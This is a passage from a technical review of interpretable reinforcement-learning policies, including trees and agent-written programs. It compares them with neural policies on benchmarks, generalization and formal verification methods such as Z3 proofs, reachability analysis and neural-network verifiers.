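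Prior knowledge could explain some of this success, since models that have read the same texts may make the same choices. This is not necessarily a flaw, because people also rely on shared background when they cooperate with strangers. Memorizing the benchmark is a less likely explanation, because GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six Overcooked layouts, and its programs still beat all the neural methods on them. The agents also did well on two new layouts.

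### When a program stops being readable

Coding agents can produce far more code than a person wants to read. Guo and colleagues' Lunar Lander program has 59 lines, while the Dorado program has more than 470. Length alone is a poor guide to how hard a program is to work with, and Weng proposes counting the rules, states and tests someone has to keep in mind to make one change safely. By that measure, 500 lines in separate, well-tested parts can be easier to work with than 80 lines that all affect one another. If an agent keeps adding patches and never simplifies the program, Weng expects it to become a "big ball of mud" that even the agent can't maintain.

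A planner creates a different problem, because its behavior can be hard to predict even when its code is short and clear. The Ant program's planning routine is about a dozen lines long. Those lines show how the program chooses a correction, but a reader has to run it to find out which correction it will choose in a given state, because the choice depends on dozens of random sequences and a simulation of the robot's body. The code does limit the size of each correction, so a reader can work out the basic gait and how far the robot's commands may depart from it.

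Some planners are less opaque. Some of the programs that Gemini wrote for NoiseWorld estimate how each type of cell behaves, then recalculate the best route at every step. A person who looks at the map and these estimates can often guess the route. How opaque a planner is depends on the model it uses, because people can think through a grid of 100 cells but not the contact forces on four legs.

Small programs can be hard to interpret too. One of Garnier and colleagues' drag controllers is only a few lines long, but its first line multiplies all the sensor readings by a list of fitted weights, so reading it is like reading one layer of a neural network. The Montezuma program has the opposite problem, because its moves are all explicit but it contains no reasons for them.

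A questionnaire like the one for the cart-pole tree would also work for these programs. People who can answer the questions only by running the program can still inspect its goals and limits, but they are studying its behavior from the outside, as they would with a neural network. None of the studies in this section reports such a test with people. Chirra and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to help interpret the programs their agents had written.

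## Measuring performance against a neural policy

Results on the half-cheetah task show how much a comparison depends on the teacher. The 9,757-node tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted in 2018 earned 4,014, or 96% of its teacher's return. In 2026, Ringer and Tokic extracted a much smaller tree, with at most 1,024 leaves, that earned 5,023, or 56% of its teacher's 8,898. The newer tree earns more than the older one, and looks worse as a share of the teacher's return only because its teacher was much better.

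### A protocol

A fair comparison between a readable policy and a neural one would follow these rules:

1. Give both policies the same inputs, including any information about earlier steps.
2. Train both on the same reward.
3. Give both the same number of simulator steps, counting those that trained a teacher.
4. Train each kind many times from different random seeds, and report the runs that failed.
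5. Choose the best policy on one set of episodes and score it on new ones.
6. Plot return against policy size, and include small networks in the plot.

Atari experiments often give the teacher and the student different inputs. In their 2025 study, Kohler and colleagues took teachers from a public collection of networks trained to play from pixels, but gave the students lists of objects. If the list leaves out something important, the student will lose points however well it learns. An earlier paper by Kohler and colleagues gives the example of the oxygen gauge in Seaquest, a submarine game. Training a network on the same object list would show how much of the loss comes from the list.

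An extracted tree depends on its teacher's training, so any claim that extraction learns faster must count the teacher's training steps too. When Bastani and colleagues plotted return against training episodes on cart-pole, they included the teacher's episodes in VIPER's total. Someone who already has a good network can reasonably leave out the teacher's training.

Scores also need a common scale. Many papers report that a policy "solved" a task, meaning that its average return passed some threshold, but the thresholds vary. For Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot, Ringer and Tokic set the threshold at 1,500 and Kohler and colleagues set it at 2,000. Ringer and Tokic's tree averaged 1,815, so it solves the task only by the first standard. On Pendulum, their tree scored −207, just missing their own threshold of −200 but easily passing the 2025 study's threshold of −400. It is safer to report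 the raw return along with the scores of the teacher and of random play.

### Comparing the size of a tree and a network

Counting nodes is a reasonable way to compare two trees, but a network has no nodes of that kind. Kohler and colleagues therefore rewrite every policy as plain Python that does one operation after another, with no loops or calls to a machine-learning library. They call this unfolding. This is an unfolded linear policy for Mountain Car, slightly simplified:

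```
left  =  0.969*position - 30.830*velocity + 0.575
coast = -0.205*position + 22.592*velocity - 0.630
right = -0.763*position +  8.237*velocity + 0.054
take the action with the highest number
```

Suppose the car is near the bottom of the valley, at position −0.5, and rolling right at a speed of 0.02. The three numbers are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the policy pushes right. If the car is rolling left at the same speed, they are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, and the policy pushes left. In both cases the policy builds up speed by pushing the car in the direction it is already moving.

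Kohler and colleagues then measure time per decision, as a proxy for how hard it is to work out one action by hand, and file size, as a proxy for how hard it is to read the whole policy. Trees take less time per decision than networks, but a small network can have a smaller file than a tree. Both measures are substitutes for testing people, although the results broadly agree with earlier user studies.

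Unfolding is necessary because software can distort the measurements. In the 2024 paper by Kohler and colleagues, the tree policy for Pong took about 10 microseconds per decision in plain Python and 204 in scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library, while the neural policy took 332. Changing the software therefore made a much bigger difference than replacing the network with a tree.

### Where the loss appears

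The 2025 study by Kohler and colleagues is the broadest comparison so far. It fitted about 40,000 policies to neural teachers, using linear formulas, axis-aligned trees, slanted trees and very small networks. The trees had between 4 and 128 nodes. On classic control tasks such as cart-pole and Mountain Car, the fitted policies almost always matched their teachers. On MuJoCo's simulated robots and on Atari games, the average fitted policy performed worse than its teacher. The evidence is uneven because about 35,000 of the policies were for classic control, 5,000 for MuJoCo and only 400 for Atari.

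No type of policy was best in every environment. Small networks tended to do best on classic control and trees on Atari. A small network offered the best combination of return and simplicity on Lunar Lander, and a tree did on Pong. Some fairly simple policies solved Pong and half-cheetah, but half-cheetah counted as solved at a return of 3,000, about a third of what Ringer and Tokic's teacher achieved. No policy solved Seaquest, which has 180 inputs. Since the small networks failed there too, the tree form can't fully explain the failure.

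Kohler and colleagues also found that the number of inputs best predicted how complex a task's good policies were. Part of this relationship comes from how complexity is measured, since a linear formula has a coefficient for every input even if most of them hardly matter.

Kohler and colleagues report more favorable results for their 2024 method, INTERPRETER. Its trees, which can test the difference between two inputs, matched their teachers on half-cheetah and Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, but failed on Walker2d and Hopper, a one-legged robot. On the eight Atari games, 64 nodes were enough to match the teacher in all but two, one of which was Tennis.

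For Tennis, Kohler and colleagues extracted one 32-node tree for when the player is above the net and another for when the player is below it, then added a rule that picks between them. This combination beat a single 64-node tree, although it is about the same size. The extraction method had therefore failed to find a better tree of that size, so the single tree's weaker result was partly a training problem. A low return at a given size may reflect the search rather than the form of the policy.

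The half-cheetah results are harder to reconcile. INTERPRETER's trees matched a teacher trained with SAC, a standard method for continuous actions, while Ringer and Tokic's far larger trees kept only 56% of an SAC teacher's return. Both teachers came from the same public collection, and Ringer and Tokic say they used INTERPRETER's extraction method. INTERPRETER's slanted nodes could explain the gap if the newer trees lacked them, and the newer paper mentions only a standard tree-fitting program. Until someone reruns both experiments, 56% looks like the more cautious figure to plan with, since it fits the average loss on MuJoCo in the 2025 study.

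INTERPRETER also casts doubt on VIPER's advantage over DAgger. Bastani and colleagues needed about a tenth as many nodes to play Pong perfectly with VIPER as with DAgger. But when Kohler and colleagues compared the two ways of weighting states on the original Atari version of Pong, trees with the same number of nodes performed about equally well. They suggest several possible reasons, including that their trees used slanted nodes and that they limited the number of leaves instead of the depth. A depth limit can allow thousands of nodes that add little, so the tenfold difference may depend on how the experiment controlled tree size.

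### Return at each size

Ringer and Tokic started with large trees and cut them down step by step. These are some of the returns before pruning:

| Task | Neural teacher | Tree with up to 1,024 leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 488 |
| Acrobot | −84 | −86 |
| Lunar Lander | 149 | 233 |
| Lunar Lander, continuous | 262 | 236 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Half-cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

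The large losses are again on half-cheetah and Walker2d. On the ordinary version of Lunar Lander, the tree beat its teacher by 84 points. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the teacher was overfitted and that the simpler policy generalized better. But the teacher was also weak, since Hu and colleagues trained a PPO network that scored 283 on this game. The result shows only that a tree can improve on a mediocre network.

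The size of an unpruned tree is a poor guide to how many leaves a task needs. Trees for cart-pole kept growing until they reached the limit, but one could be pruned to six leaves with no loss in performance.

Their most successful pruning method counts how often the policy visits each node, removes a batch of the least-visited ones, and runs the smaller tree to measure its return. If the return is too low, the method splits the batch in half and tries each half separately. Visit counts alone would be dangerous, because a rarely used node may be the one that prevents a crash. The minimum acceptable return at step *i* is

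$$R_{\min,i} = \min\left(\max(R_{i-1} - \Delta,\ \Phi),\ \Gamma\right)$$

where *R*~i−1~ is the return of the previous tree, Δ is the largest loss allowed in one step, Φ is an absolute floor, and Γ is the original return minus Δ. Suppose the original tree scored 200, Δ is 10 and Φ is 100. If the previous tree scored 170, the next one needs at least 160. If the previous tree scored 220 by luck, the next one needs only 190. Many small losses can therefore add up until the return reaches the floor.

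For the continuous version of Lunar Lander, the results include these:

| Leaves | Average return | Spread (±) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 769 | 230.6 | 110.2 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 |
| 33 | 194.1 | 119.0 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 |

The tree with 32 leaves performs much better than the tree with 116, perhaps because further pruning removed some harmful branches. A comparison should therefore show the whole curve of return against tree size, since stopping at 116 leaves would suggest that a small tree loses almost half the return.

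The spread is large enough to make some of these differences meaningless. If each average came from 100 episodes, its standard error would be between 9 and 16 points. The difference in average score between the trees with 32 and 33 leaves would then be well within the noise, but the difference between those with 32 and 116 leaves would not.

Choosing the best point on the curve also favors trees that scored well by chance. The 32-leaf tree scored only slightly above 200, the usual threshold for solving this task, so it might fall below that in a second test. Kohler and colleagues address this by rerunning each chosen policy on 100 new episodes.

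### Racing on new tracks

A readable policy might be worth having despite a lower return if it handles unfamiliar situations better. The best-known evidence comes from Verma and colleagues, who trained racing programs and neural policies on one easy track and one hard track, then tested them on four new tracks, two similar in difficulty to each training track. The neural policies were faster on the training tracks but crashed on all four new ones, while the programs finished every time.

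Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs transferred because they drove more slowly. To test this, they trained new neural drivers with a more cautious reward:

$$r = \beta V\cos\theta - |V\sin\theta| - V|d|$$

*V* is the car's speed, θ is its angle to the track, and *d* is its distance from the center line, where 1 is the edge of the track. The original reward has β = 1 and the cautious one has β = 0.5. When the car points straight along the track, the reward simplifies to *V*(β − |*d*|). The original reward therefore increases with speed anywhere on the track, but the cautious reward is negative when the car is more than halfway to the edge, and driving faster makes it more negative.

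The table combines the results of both experiments. Lap times are in minutes and seconds, and the last column shows how many of the cautious networks could finish.

| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed after 1,608 m | 1:48 | 10 of those 13 |
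| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed after 1,902 m | 1:54 | 9 of those 13 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
| Alpine 2 | 3:16 | crashed after 1,688 m | 3:13 | all 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed after 3,232 m | 2:46 | all 4 |

The Aalborg results show that a neural driver can transfer to new tracks. All four networks that learned Aalborg finished both new tracks, and on average they were faster than the program on all three tracks. However, most runs never learned the training track. Counting every seed, only about a third of the networks trained on G-Track-1 and a quarter of those trained on Aalborg could finish a given new track.

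This matters less to someone who can train 15 networks and keep the best one, since they lose only computing time. The programs' perfect record is also limited evidence of reliability, because it comes from three training runs, and programs found by the same search method often crashed in the later PROPEL experiments.

Slow driving doesn't fully explain why the program did better on new tracks. On G-Track-1, it was 16 seconds a lap faster than the cautious networks, yet it finished both new tracks while some of those networks crashed. Its steering was also much smoother than the original network's (a standard deviation of 0.13, compared with 0.60), which could help on an unfamiliar bend at any speed.

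The reanalysis doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reward. Rajabpour and colleagues took the results for the original reward from the 2018 paper instead of retraining those networks, so other differences in training may have contributed. They expect programs would also stop transferring if a search made them as fast as the original networks, but they haven't tested this.

Verma and colleagues also randomly blocked the readings for engine speed and track position, the two sensors that matter most to the programs. With a 50% chance of blocking, the neural driver crashed after 21 meters on the easy track and the program after 1,976. On Aalborg, the neural driver crashed after 71 meters and the program after 1,477. Rajabpour and colleagues did not repeat this test with their cautious drivers, so this result remains unchallenged.

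### Karel on larger grids

In the Karel grid world, Trivedi and colleagues trained policies on small grids and tested them on grids of 100 by 100 cells. LEAPS's programs still scored a perfect 1.00 at climbing stairs and escaping a maze, while the neural policies scored between 0.00 and 0.04.

Some of those low scores reflect failures to learn rather than failures to generalize. One neural policy took the whole grid as input, so it couldn't run on a larger one. Trivedi and colleagues retrained it from scratch on the large grid, where it failed to learn and scored 0.00. The recurrent network had barely learned to climb small staircases, so it had little to transfer. The clear failure to generalize is in the maze, where the same kind of network fell from 1.00 to 0.04.

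Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same local perceptions as the programs, plus its own last action:

| Task | LEAPS programs, small grid | LEAPS programs, 100 × 100 | Simple network, small grid | Simple network, 100 × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Escape a maze | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Add to existing markers | 0.81 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
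| Visit four corners | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvest every cell | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.04 |

The network solved four of the five tasks perfectly at both sizes, and on two of them it was far better than the programs. This is probably because a policy that receives only neighboring cells as input has no information about the grid's size. It can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size. The programs' original advantage may have come mostly from this restricted view, which the policy language imposes on every program.

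The network also benefited from a search over 216 combinations of settings and, on most tasks, from training on every possible placement of the agent and the goal. Rajabpour and colleagues report that four other combinations generalized about as well as the one they chose, so the result doesn't depend on a single lucky setting. But the comparison used LEAPS's programs from 2021. Hill climbing has since solved all these tasks perfectly on small grids, so its programs would be a stronger baseline.

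The Harvesting scores in the table are hard to judge because episodes on the large grid ended after 10,000 steps in the reanalysis. Moving to each of the 10,000 cells and picking up its marker takes nearly 20,000 actions, so even a perfect policy would have collected only about half of the markers and could not have scored 1. The network's score of 0.04 is still poor.

### Parking

Neither kind of policy did well at getting a car out of a tight parking space. During training, the distance between the neighboring cars was between 12.0 and 13.5 units, and in the test it was between 11.0 and 12.0. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and 15 deep Q-networks and tried each from 100 starting positions:

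| Measure | State machines, training | State machines, test | Networks, training | Networks, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 26% | 16% | 86% | 18% |
| Policies that succeeded every time | 2 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The networks learned the training task much better than the state machines, but in tighter spaces the two performed about equally badly on average. Someone who wanted one reliable policy would prefer the state machines, because two of them worked from every test position and no network did.

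That preference rests on very little data. If each network had the same one-in-15 chance of producing a perfect policy, a set of 15 would include no perfect policy about 36% of the time. The stronger finding, from the networks alone, is that a perfect training record did not predict whether a network would work in a tighter space, since six of the 15 passed every training trial but none passed every test trial.

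### The sparse maze

Rajabpour and colleagues propose a different kind of test, in which a good policy needs a data structure that networks have trouble learning. Their example is the maze with few walls, where the evolved program was breadth-first search. However, the example assumes that the agent can jump between cells, which favors the program.

A more basic problem is that the program in the published code reads the full map of walls, its own position and the position of the goal, although the task description limits the agent to sensing the cells around it. The prompt for the language model explained how to get this information. The program does all its searching on the map before the robot moves, then returns a list of actions. It therefore solves a route-planning problem with a complete map, while the network was meant to explore a maze it couldn't see.

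The network did just as badly on the size it trained on. It never learned a skill that could have transferred, so its score isn't evidence about generalization either.

A like-for-like test would give the network the map and the goal, or limit the program to local perceptions. The limited program would have to record each cell it visits and walk back from dead ends, so it would take more steps than a program that can run breadth-first search on a map. It might still beat the network, since this kind of memory is easy to write in Python, but the published experiment didn't test that.

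## Verifying a tree or a program

Testing a policy shows only what happens from the starting positions tried. In the parking experiment, even networks with a perfect training record failed in some of the tighter spaces. A proof can cover every starting position in a range. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification from falsification, which searches for a case that violates the property. If the search finds one, the policy is faulty, but a search that finds nothing may have missed a fault.

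A proof needs a precise property, a set of states and, if the property depends on what happens next, a model of the environment. For cart-pole, the property might be that the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical for 200 steps. The set might be all starting states in which the four inputs are between −0.05 and 0.05, and the model would be the equations of motion for the cart and pole. The proof wouldn't apply to a cart that starts at 0.06 or has a sticky wheel that the equations leave out.

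If a policy chooses actions partly at random, proving that it never fails may be impossible. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore defines the problem as proving that, from every starting state, the probability of failure within *k* steps stays below a threshold.

### How far can the inputs move?

Robustness is the easiest property to prove because it needs no model of the environment. It measures how much the inputs can change before the policy picks a different action. Take this tree:

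```
x > 3?
├── yes: push right
└── no:  y > 6?
         ├── yes: push right
         └── no:  push left
```

At *x* = 2.2 and *y* = 5, the tree pushes left. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, and the tree pushes right in two of them. *x* has to increase by 0.8 to reach the box where *x* is above 3, and *y* has to increase by 1 to reach the other, so the tree keeps pushing left as long as neither input changes by more than 0.8.

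This measure lets all the inputs change at once, so the distance to a box is the largest change that any single input needs. If a box required *x* to rise by 0.8 and *y* by 1, it would be 1 away. For a state *s* and a box whose sides run from *l*~i~ to *u*~i~, the robustness is

$$\varepsilon(s) = \min_{\text{boxes with another action}}\ \max_i\ \max(l_i - s_i,\ s_i - u_i,\ 0)$$

Bastani and colleagues instead solve a small optimization problem for each leaf, which gives the same answer. The formula in their paper has a maximum where it needs a minimum. As printed, it has no finite answer, because a larger disturbance can always reach the box too.

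"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" (Bastani et al., 2018) reports the robustness of a 769-node Pong tree at five random states, meaning how much each state can change before the tree might choose a different action. Each calculation took just under 2.9 seconds, and the results ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. Reluplex, then a leading verifier for neural networks, took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds to do the same for a neural policy at four of the states, and gave no answer for the fifth within an hour. Its results were accurate to within 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the tree.

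For this comparison, Bastani and colleagues trained a separate network on the tree's inputs rather than using the tree's teacher, which took images as input. Tree size also affected the timing. The 7,967-node tree from DAgger took 36 to 40 seconds per state, longer than Reluplex took on its easiest state.

A robust action isn't necessarily a good one. A tree with a single leaf is perfectly robust because it takes the same action in every state. A good policy has to change its action somewhere, so the task may require low robustness near a decision boundary.

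### Proving that a tree never loses

To prove that a policy plays well, a solver also needs the rules of the game. Bastani and colleagues didn't have a model of Atari Pong, so they wrote a simpler game in which a wall replaces the opponent. The ball bounces without friction around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and the player loses if the ball misses the paddle at the bottom, which is 8 units long. They extracted a tree with 31 nodes, which got the maximum score of 250 steps in all 50 test games.

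A game can go on forever, so a solver can't check every step individually. The proof instead uses an invariant, a statement that remains true however long the game lasts. Here, the invariant is that whenever the ball is in the top half of the screen, it will be there again within 40 steps. This limit assumes that the ball moves up or down by at least 1 unit per step, so it needs at most 20 steps to reach the bottom and 20 to return to the top. If the invariant holds, every visit to the top half leads to another one, and the player never loses.

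The next step is to turn this into a formula. The tree has a box for each leaf, and the ball follows a linear rule in free flight and another at each kind of bounce. Together, these divide the possible states into regions *S*~i~, each with one linear rule for calculating the next state. The solver looks for a sequence of states that satisfies

$$s_0 \in Y_0 \ \wedge\ \bigwedge_{t=1}^{40} \phi_t \ \wedge\ \bigwedge_{t=1}^{40} (s_t \notin Y_0)$$

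Here, *Y*~0~ is the top half of the screen, ∧ means "and", and φ~t~ requires that step *t* follows the rules. A solution is a game the tree loses, in which the ball starts in the top half, moves according to the rules for 40 steps and never returns to the top half. If there is no solution, the tree never loses.

Each φ~t~ contains one rule per region: "if the previous state was in this region, then the next state is this." All the rules must hold at once. Bastani and colleagues' paper has "or" between them, but then φ~t~ would allow any next state, because an if-then rule is automatically true when the previous state is outside its region.

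Z3, a general-purpose solver for logic and arithmetic, found a solution to the formula. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it. The 50 perfect test games had not revealed this failure.

Bastani and colleagues then examined the counterexample by hand and found a region where the tree's action was clearly bad. They added a node at the top of the tree that picks a safer action in that region. Separately, they kept the original tree and made the paddle one unit longer. Z3 proved that with either change the player never loses, and every check took just under five seconds.

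The first repair is a good argument for readable policies, because the tree was small enough for a person to trace the failure to one region and fix it without retraining. The second repair changes the game instead of the policy. Engineers can sometimes make a similar change to a real system, for example by fitting a wider part.

### Cart-pole for ten steps, and then for 200

Cart-pole is harder because its physics is nonlinear. Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that their one-split tree never lets the pole fall while the cart travels right. They replaced the equations of motion with a linear approximation, which is accurate as long as the pole is nearly upright, and checked only the first ten steps. Z3 completed the proof in 1.5 seconds.

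Ten steps are a fifth of a second, so this proof covers very little of the task. In November 2026, König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, went much further on the ordinary version of cart-pole. Their method, reachability analysis, follows whole sets of states:

1. Start with a box that contains every possible starting state.
2. Cut the box wherever the tree's thresholds cross it, so that the tree takes only one action in each piece.
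3. Calculate where that action would move each piece, and draw a new box around the result.
4. Check whether any box extends into unsafe states. If none does, go back to step 2.

Suppose the starting angles range from −0.05 to 0.05 and the tree's only threshold is −0.02. Step 2 cuts the box in two, and the tree pushes left in one piece and right in the other. If the threshold cut every box again at each step, there would be 1,024 boxes after 10 steps and more than a million after 20. König and colleagues slow this growth by dropping any box that lies inside another box with the same action, but their verifier still often runs out of memory.

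The new box in step 3 is slightly larger than the set of reachable states it covers, because that set usually isn't a box. If all the boxes contain only safe states, the policy is guaranteed to be safe in the model. If a box contains an unsafe state, the policy may still be safe, because it may never reach that state.

König and colleagues chose six cart-pole trees with nearly perfect returns, three from VIPER and three from SYMPOL. All six were safe for the first ten steps, but the verifier couldn't prove any of them safe for 200, and for one tree it could prove safety for only 27 steps. Two of the trees did fail in actual episodes, one of them from only 12 out of 100 million random starts. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 0.01% chance of including such a start.

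They also used the failures for training. The method traces an unsafe box back to earlier states, starts half of the new training episodes there, and then verifies the new tree. As a baseline, they ran the same loop with ordinary starting states. In Mountain Car, the property to verify was that the car reaches the goal within 200 steps.

| Measure | Before | Training from failures | Ordinary training |
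|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, average steps proved safe | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Cart-pole, average return | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Mountain Car, share of starts proved | 55.7% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Mountain Car, runs with a complete proof | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Mountain Car, average return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

The Mountain Car result is strong, since earlier proofs for this task, including one for neural policies, covered only 15% to 30% of the starting positions. But much of the improvement came from training further and checking again, as the baseline also produced a complete proof in 46 runs. On cart-pole, no run reached 200 steps, mostly because of the memory limit, and the safer trees had lower returns. König and colleagues think returns fell because the new training episodes ended at step 200, while returns are measured over 500 steps.

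Cart-pole has only four inputs, and these trees are small. More inputs and larger trees both make the calculation harder, so a proof for a robot with dozens of inputs would need a much better way of storing the sets.

### Proving that the pole comes to rest

A policy can keep the pole up while letting it wobble forever, so stability needs a separate proof. Bastani and colleagues proved stability for the tree they had extracted from a classical controller. That tree has linear formulas at its leaves.

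The standard tool for proving stability is a Lyapunov function, which works like a measure of energy. It is zero at rest, positive elsewhere nearby, and decreases as the system moves. For example, if a system has one variable *s* that changes at the rate −*s*, then *V*(*s*) = *s*² is a Lyapunov function, because it changes at the rate 2*s* × (−*s*) = −2*s*², which is negative unless *s* is 0.

For cart-pole, the function has the form *V*(*s*) = *s*^T^*Ps*, where *P* is a table of 16 numbers that the solver has to find. The solver also has to show that *V* decreases from each of the infinitely many states in some region. It does this by rewriting polynomials as sums of squares, which can't be negative. For example, *x*² − 2*xy* + 2*y*² equals (*x* − *y*)² + *y*², so it is never negative.

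This works only for polynomials, so Bastani and colleagues replaced the equations of motion with a degree-five polynomial approximation. The solver took 3.9 seconds to find a region that includes every state in which all four inputs are within 0.03 of rest. A method that checks the region piece by piece ran for more than ten minutes and covered about a quadrillionth of the same volume.

The general argument has a gap. The solver analyzes only the formula in the leaf that contains the rest position, and Bastani and colleagues then take the part of the proven region that lies inside that leaf's box. But a system that starts there could cross into another leaf's box on its way to rest, where a different formula applies. To rule this out, the region defined by *V* must fit entirely inside the original leaf's box.

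### Verifiers for neural networks have improved

In 2018, Bastani and colleagues knew of no way to prove that a neural policy is stable except checking its states piece by piece. The annual competition for neural-network verifiers now includes a benchmark for stability proofs, with 80 questions about a small network that flies a simulated drone (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

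The best tools calculate bounds on the network's output and split the problem when the bounds are too loose. For example, suppose a tiny network calculates max(0, *x*) + max(0, 1 − *x*) for *x* between 0 and 1, and its output has to stay below 1.6. Each term is between 0 and 1, so the first bound on the sum is 2, which is too loose. The tool then splits the range at 0.5. In the lower half, the first term is at most 0.5 and the second at most 1, so the sum is at most 1.5. The upper half gives the same bound, which completes the proof. Real tools use far better bounds and process thousands of pieces at once on graphics processors.

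Progress in verifying neural networks is clearest on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools completed all 186 checks, with less than two minutes allowed for each. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47.

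Coding agents have also contributed to this progress. Vibecheck, a verifier that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built with Claude Code in two months, came second overall.

Larger networks are still difficult to verify. On 60 questions about image classifiers, chosen partly because earlier attempts had failed, the best tool answered 38. The tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues found that 94 of the fourth-placed tool's answers, and one of the winner's, were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. They want every tool to eventually produce a proof that another program can check.

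Most of these questions concern a single decision by the network. Proving that a policy is safe over time is harder, because small errors in the bounds can build up from step to step. A separate competition covers networks that control a moving system. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* describes better results there than the year before, with some tools running up to ten times faster.

Another approach is to train a second network as a certificate, a function whose existence proves the property. One kind of certificate is a Lyapunov function, and another separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes how a computer can find certificates by alternating between two steps. The computer trains the network on sampled states until the certificate's conditions hold there, and then a solver uses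 the full model of the system to check the conditions everywhere. Any state that violates them can be added to the training data.

A solver checks the certificate, so no person has to be able to read it. A certificate can also cover a neural policy, and some methods train the two together. The 2026 competition included 12 questions about certificates for control tasks with two to six inputs. Three tools answered all 12, with six proofs and six counterexamples. The networks in these questions have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, about the size of the cart-pole networks in earlier sections.

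The timings from 2018 are therefore a poor guide to choosing between a tree and a network today. For a small network with a handful of inputs, ease of verification is no longer a strong reason to replace it with a tree. Trees still have the advantage that cutting a box at their thresholds is exact, while tools for networks often have to approximate. A person may also be able to trace a counterexample to one node and repair that node, as in toy Pong, whereas a faulty network usually needs more training.

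### Drones that send each other messages

A proof about an extracted tree doesn't apply to the neural network it came from. In toy Pong, the tree's counterexample didn't occur with the original network, but Bastani and colleagues note that they couldn't tell whether the network had others. This doesn't matter if the tree is the policy that gets deployed, but some researchers want to keep the network and use proofs about the tree as assurance about the network.

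In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (June 2026), Farooq and Iqbal distilled the neural policies of simulated drone teams into decision trees in order to verify them. The drones search for three targets on a 20 by 20 grid, and at every step they send each other one of 128 possible messages. For a team of five, the researchers extracted a tree of about 1,800 nodes for each drone. The trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of states. Agreement fell to 78.2% when the trees received only the drones' raw observations, so most of the difference came from inputs the researchers designed, such as the distance to the nearest target.

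They then translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of an event in a system with finitely many states. They checked 18 properties, including these:

| Property within 200 steps | Requirement | Result for the trees | Networks in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two drones collide | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone leaves the area | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
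| The team reaches at least one target | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| The team reaches all three targets | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The trees met 16 of the 18 requirements, including all five for safety. The check took 52 minutes for five drones and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven.

These results are closer to careful estimates than to proofs. Five drones have too many combined states to check, so PRISM checked two drones at a time, while the others followed a statistical model based on 1,000 simulated runs. The PRISM model also replaced each leaf's fixed action with a random choice. If the network agrees with a leaf's action in 94% of the test samples that reach it, the model takes that action with a probability of 94% and a random other action the rest of the time.

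Farooq and Iqbal are open about these approximations, but one of their safety arguments is wrong. For seven drones, they add up the collision probabilities of all 21 pairs and get 0.41%. They then allow for an error of 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points in all, and conclude that the total stays well below the 1% limit. With that error added, the total is actually about 2.1%. The true error may be much smaller, since simulations of seven drones gave 0.38%, but the calculation doesn't guarantee that the team meets the limit.

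The link from the trees back to the networks is weaker still. Let *p̂* be the probability of failure for the tree, ε the share of states in which it disagrees with the network, and *H* the number of steps. Farooq and Iqbal give this bound on the network's probability of failure:

$$p \le \hat{p} + H\varepsilon$$

With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, the second term is 4.2, which is roughly how many times a tree and its network would disagree during one episode. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless, as they acknowledge. Their evidence that the networks are safe is therefore the simulation in the last column of the table, which they could have run without any trees.

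For the bound to be useful here, the tree and the network must disagree in no more than one state in 40,000, which would limit the added collision risk over 200 steps to half a percentage point.

High agreement cannot replace such a bound, because a single state can decide the outcome. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) describes a simulated taxi that must complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger when it has fewer than four units of fuel. One network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of states but met the requirement with probability 0. On a simpler version without the fuel rule, two networks that chose well in only 39% of states succeeded every time, because they never reached the states where they were wrong.

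Gross found this without a tree, by running the network in every state it can reach, recording the action and the possible next states, and calculating the exact probability of success (up to a small rounding error). The largest task had 16,496 states. When a task is this small, extracting a tree doesn't help verify the network and only introduces disagreements between the two. The approach doesn't extend easily to the drones, because the number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of drones.

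### Loops, Python and planners

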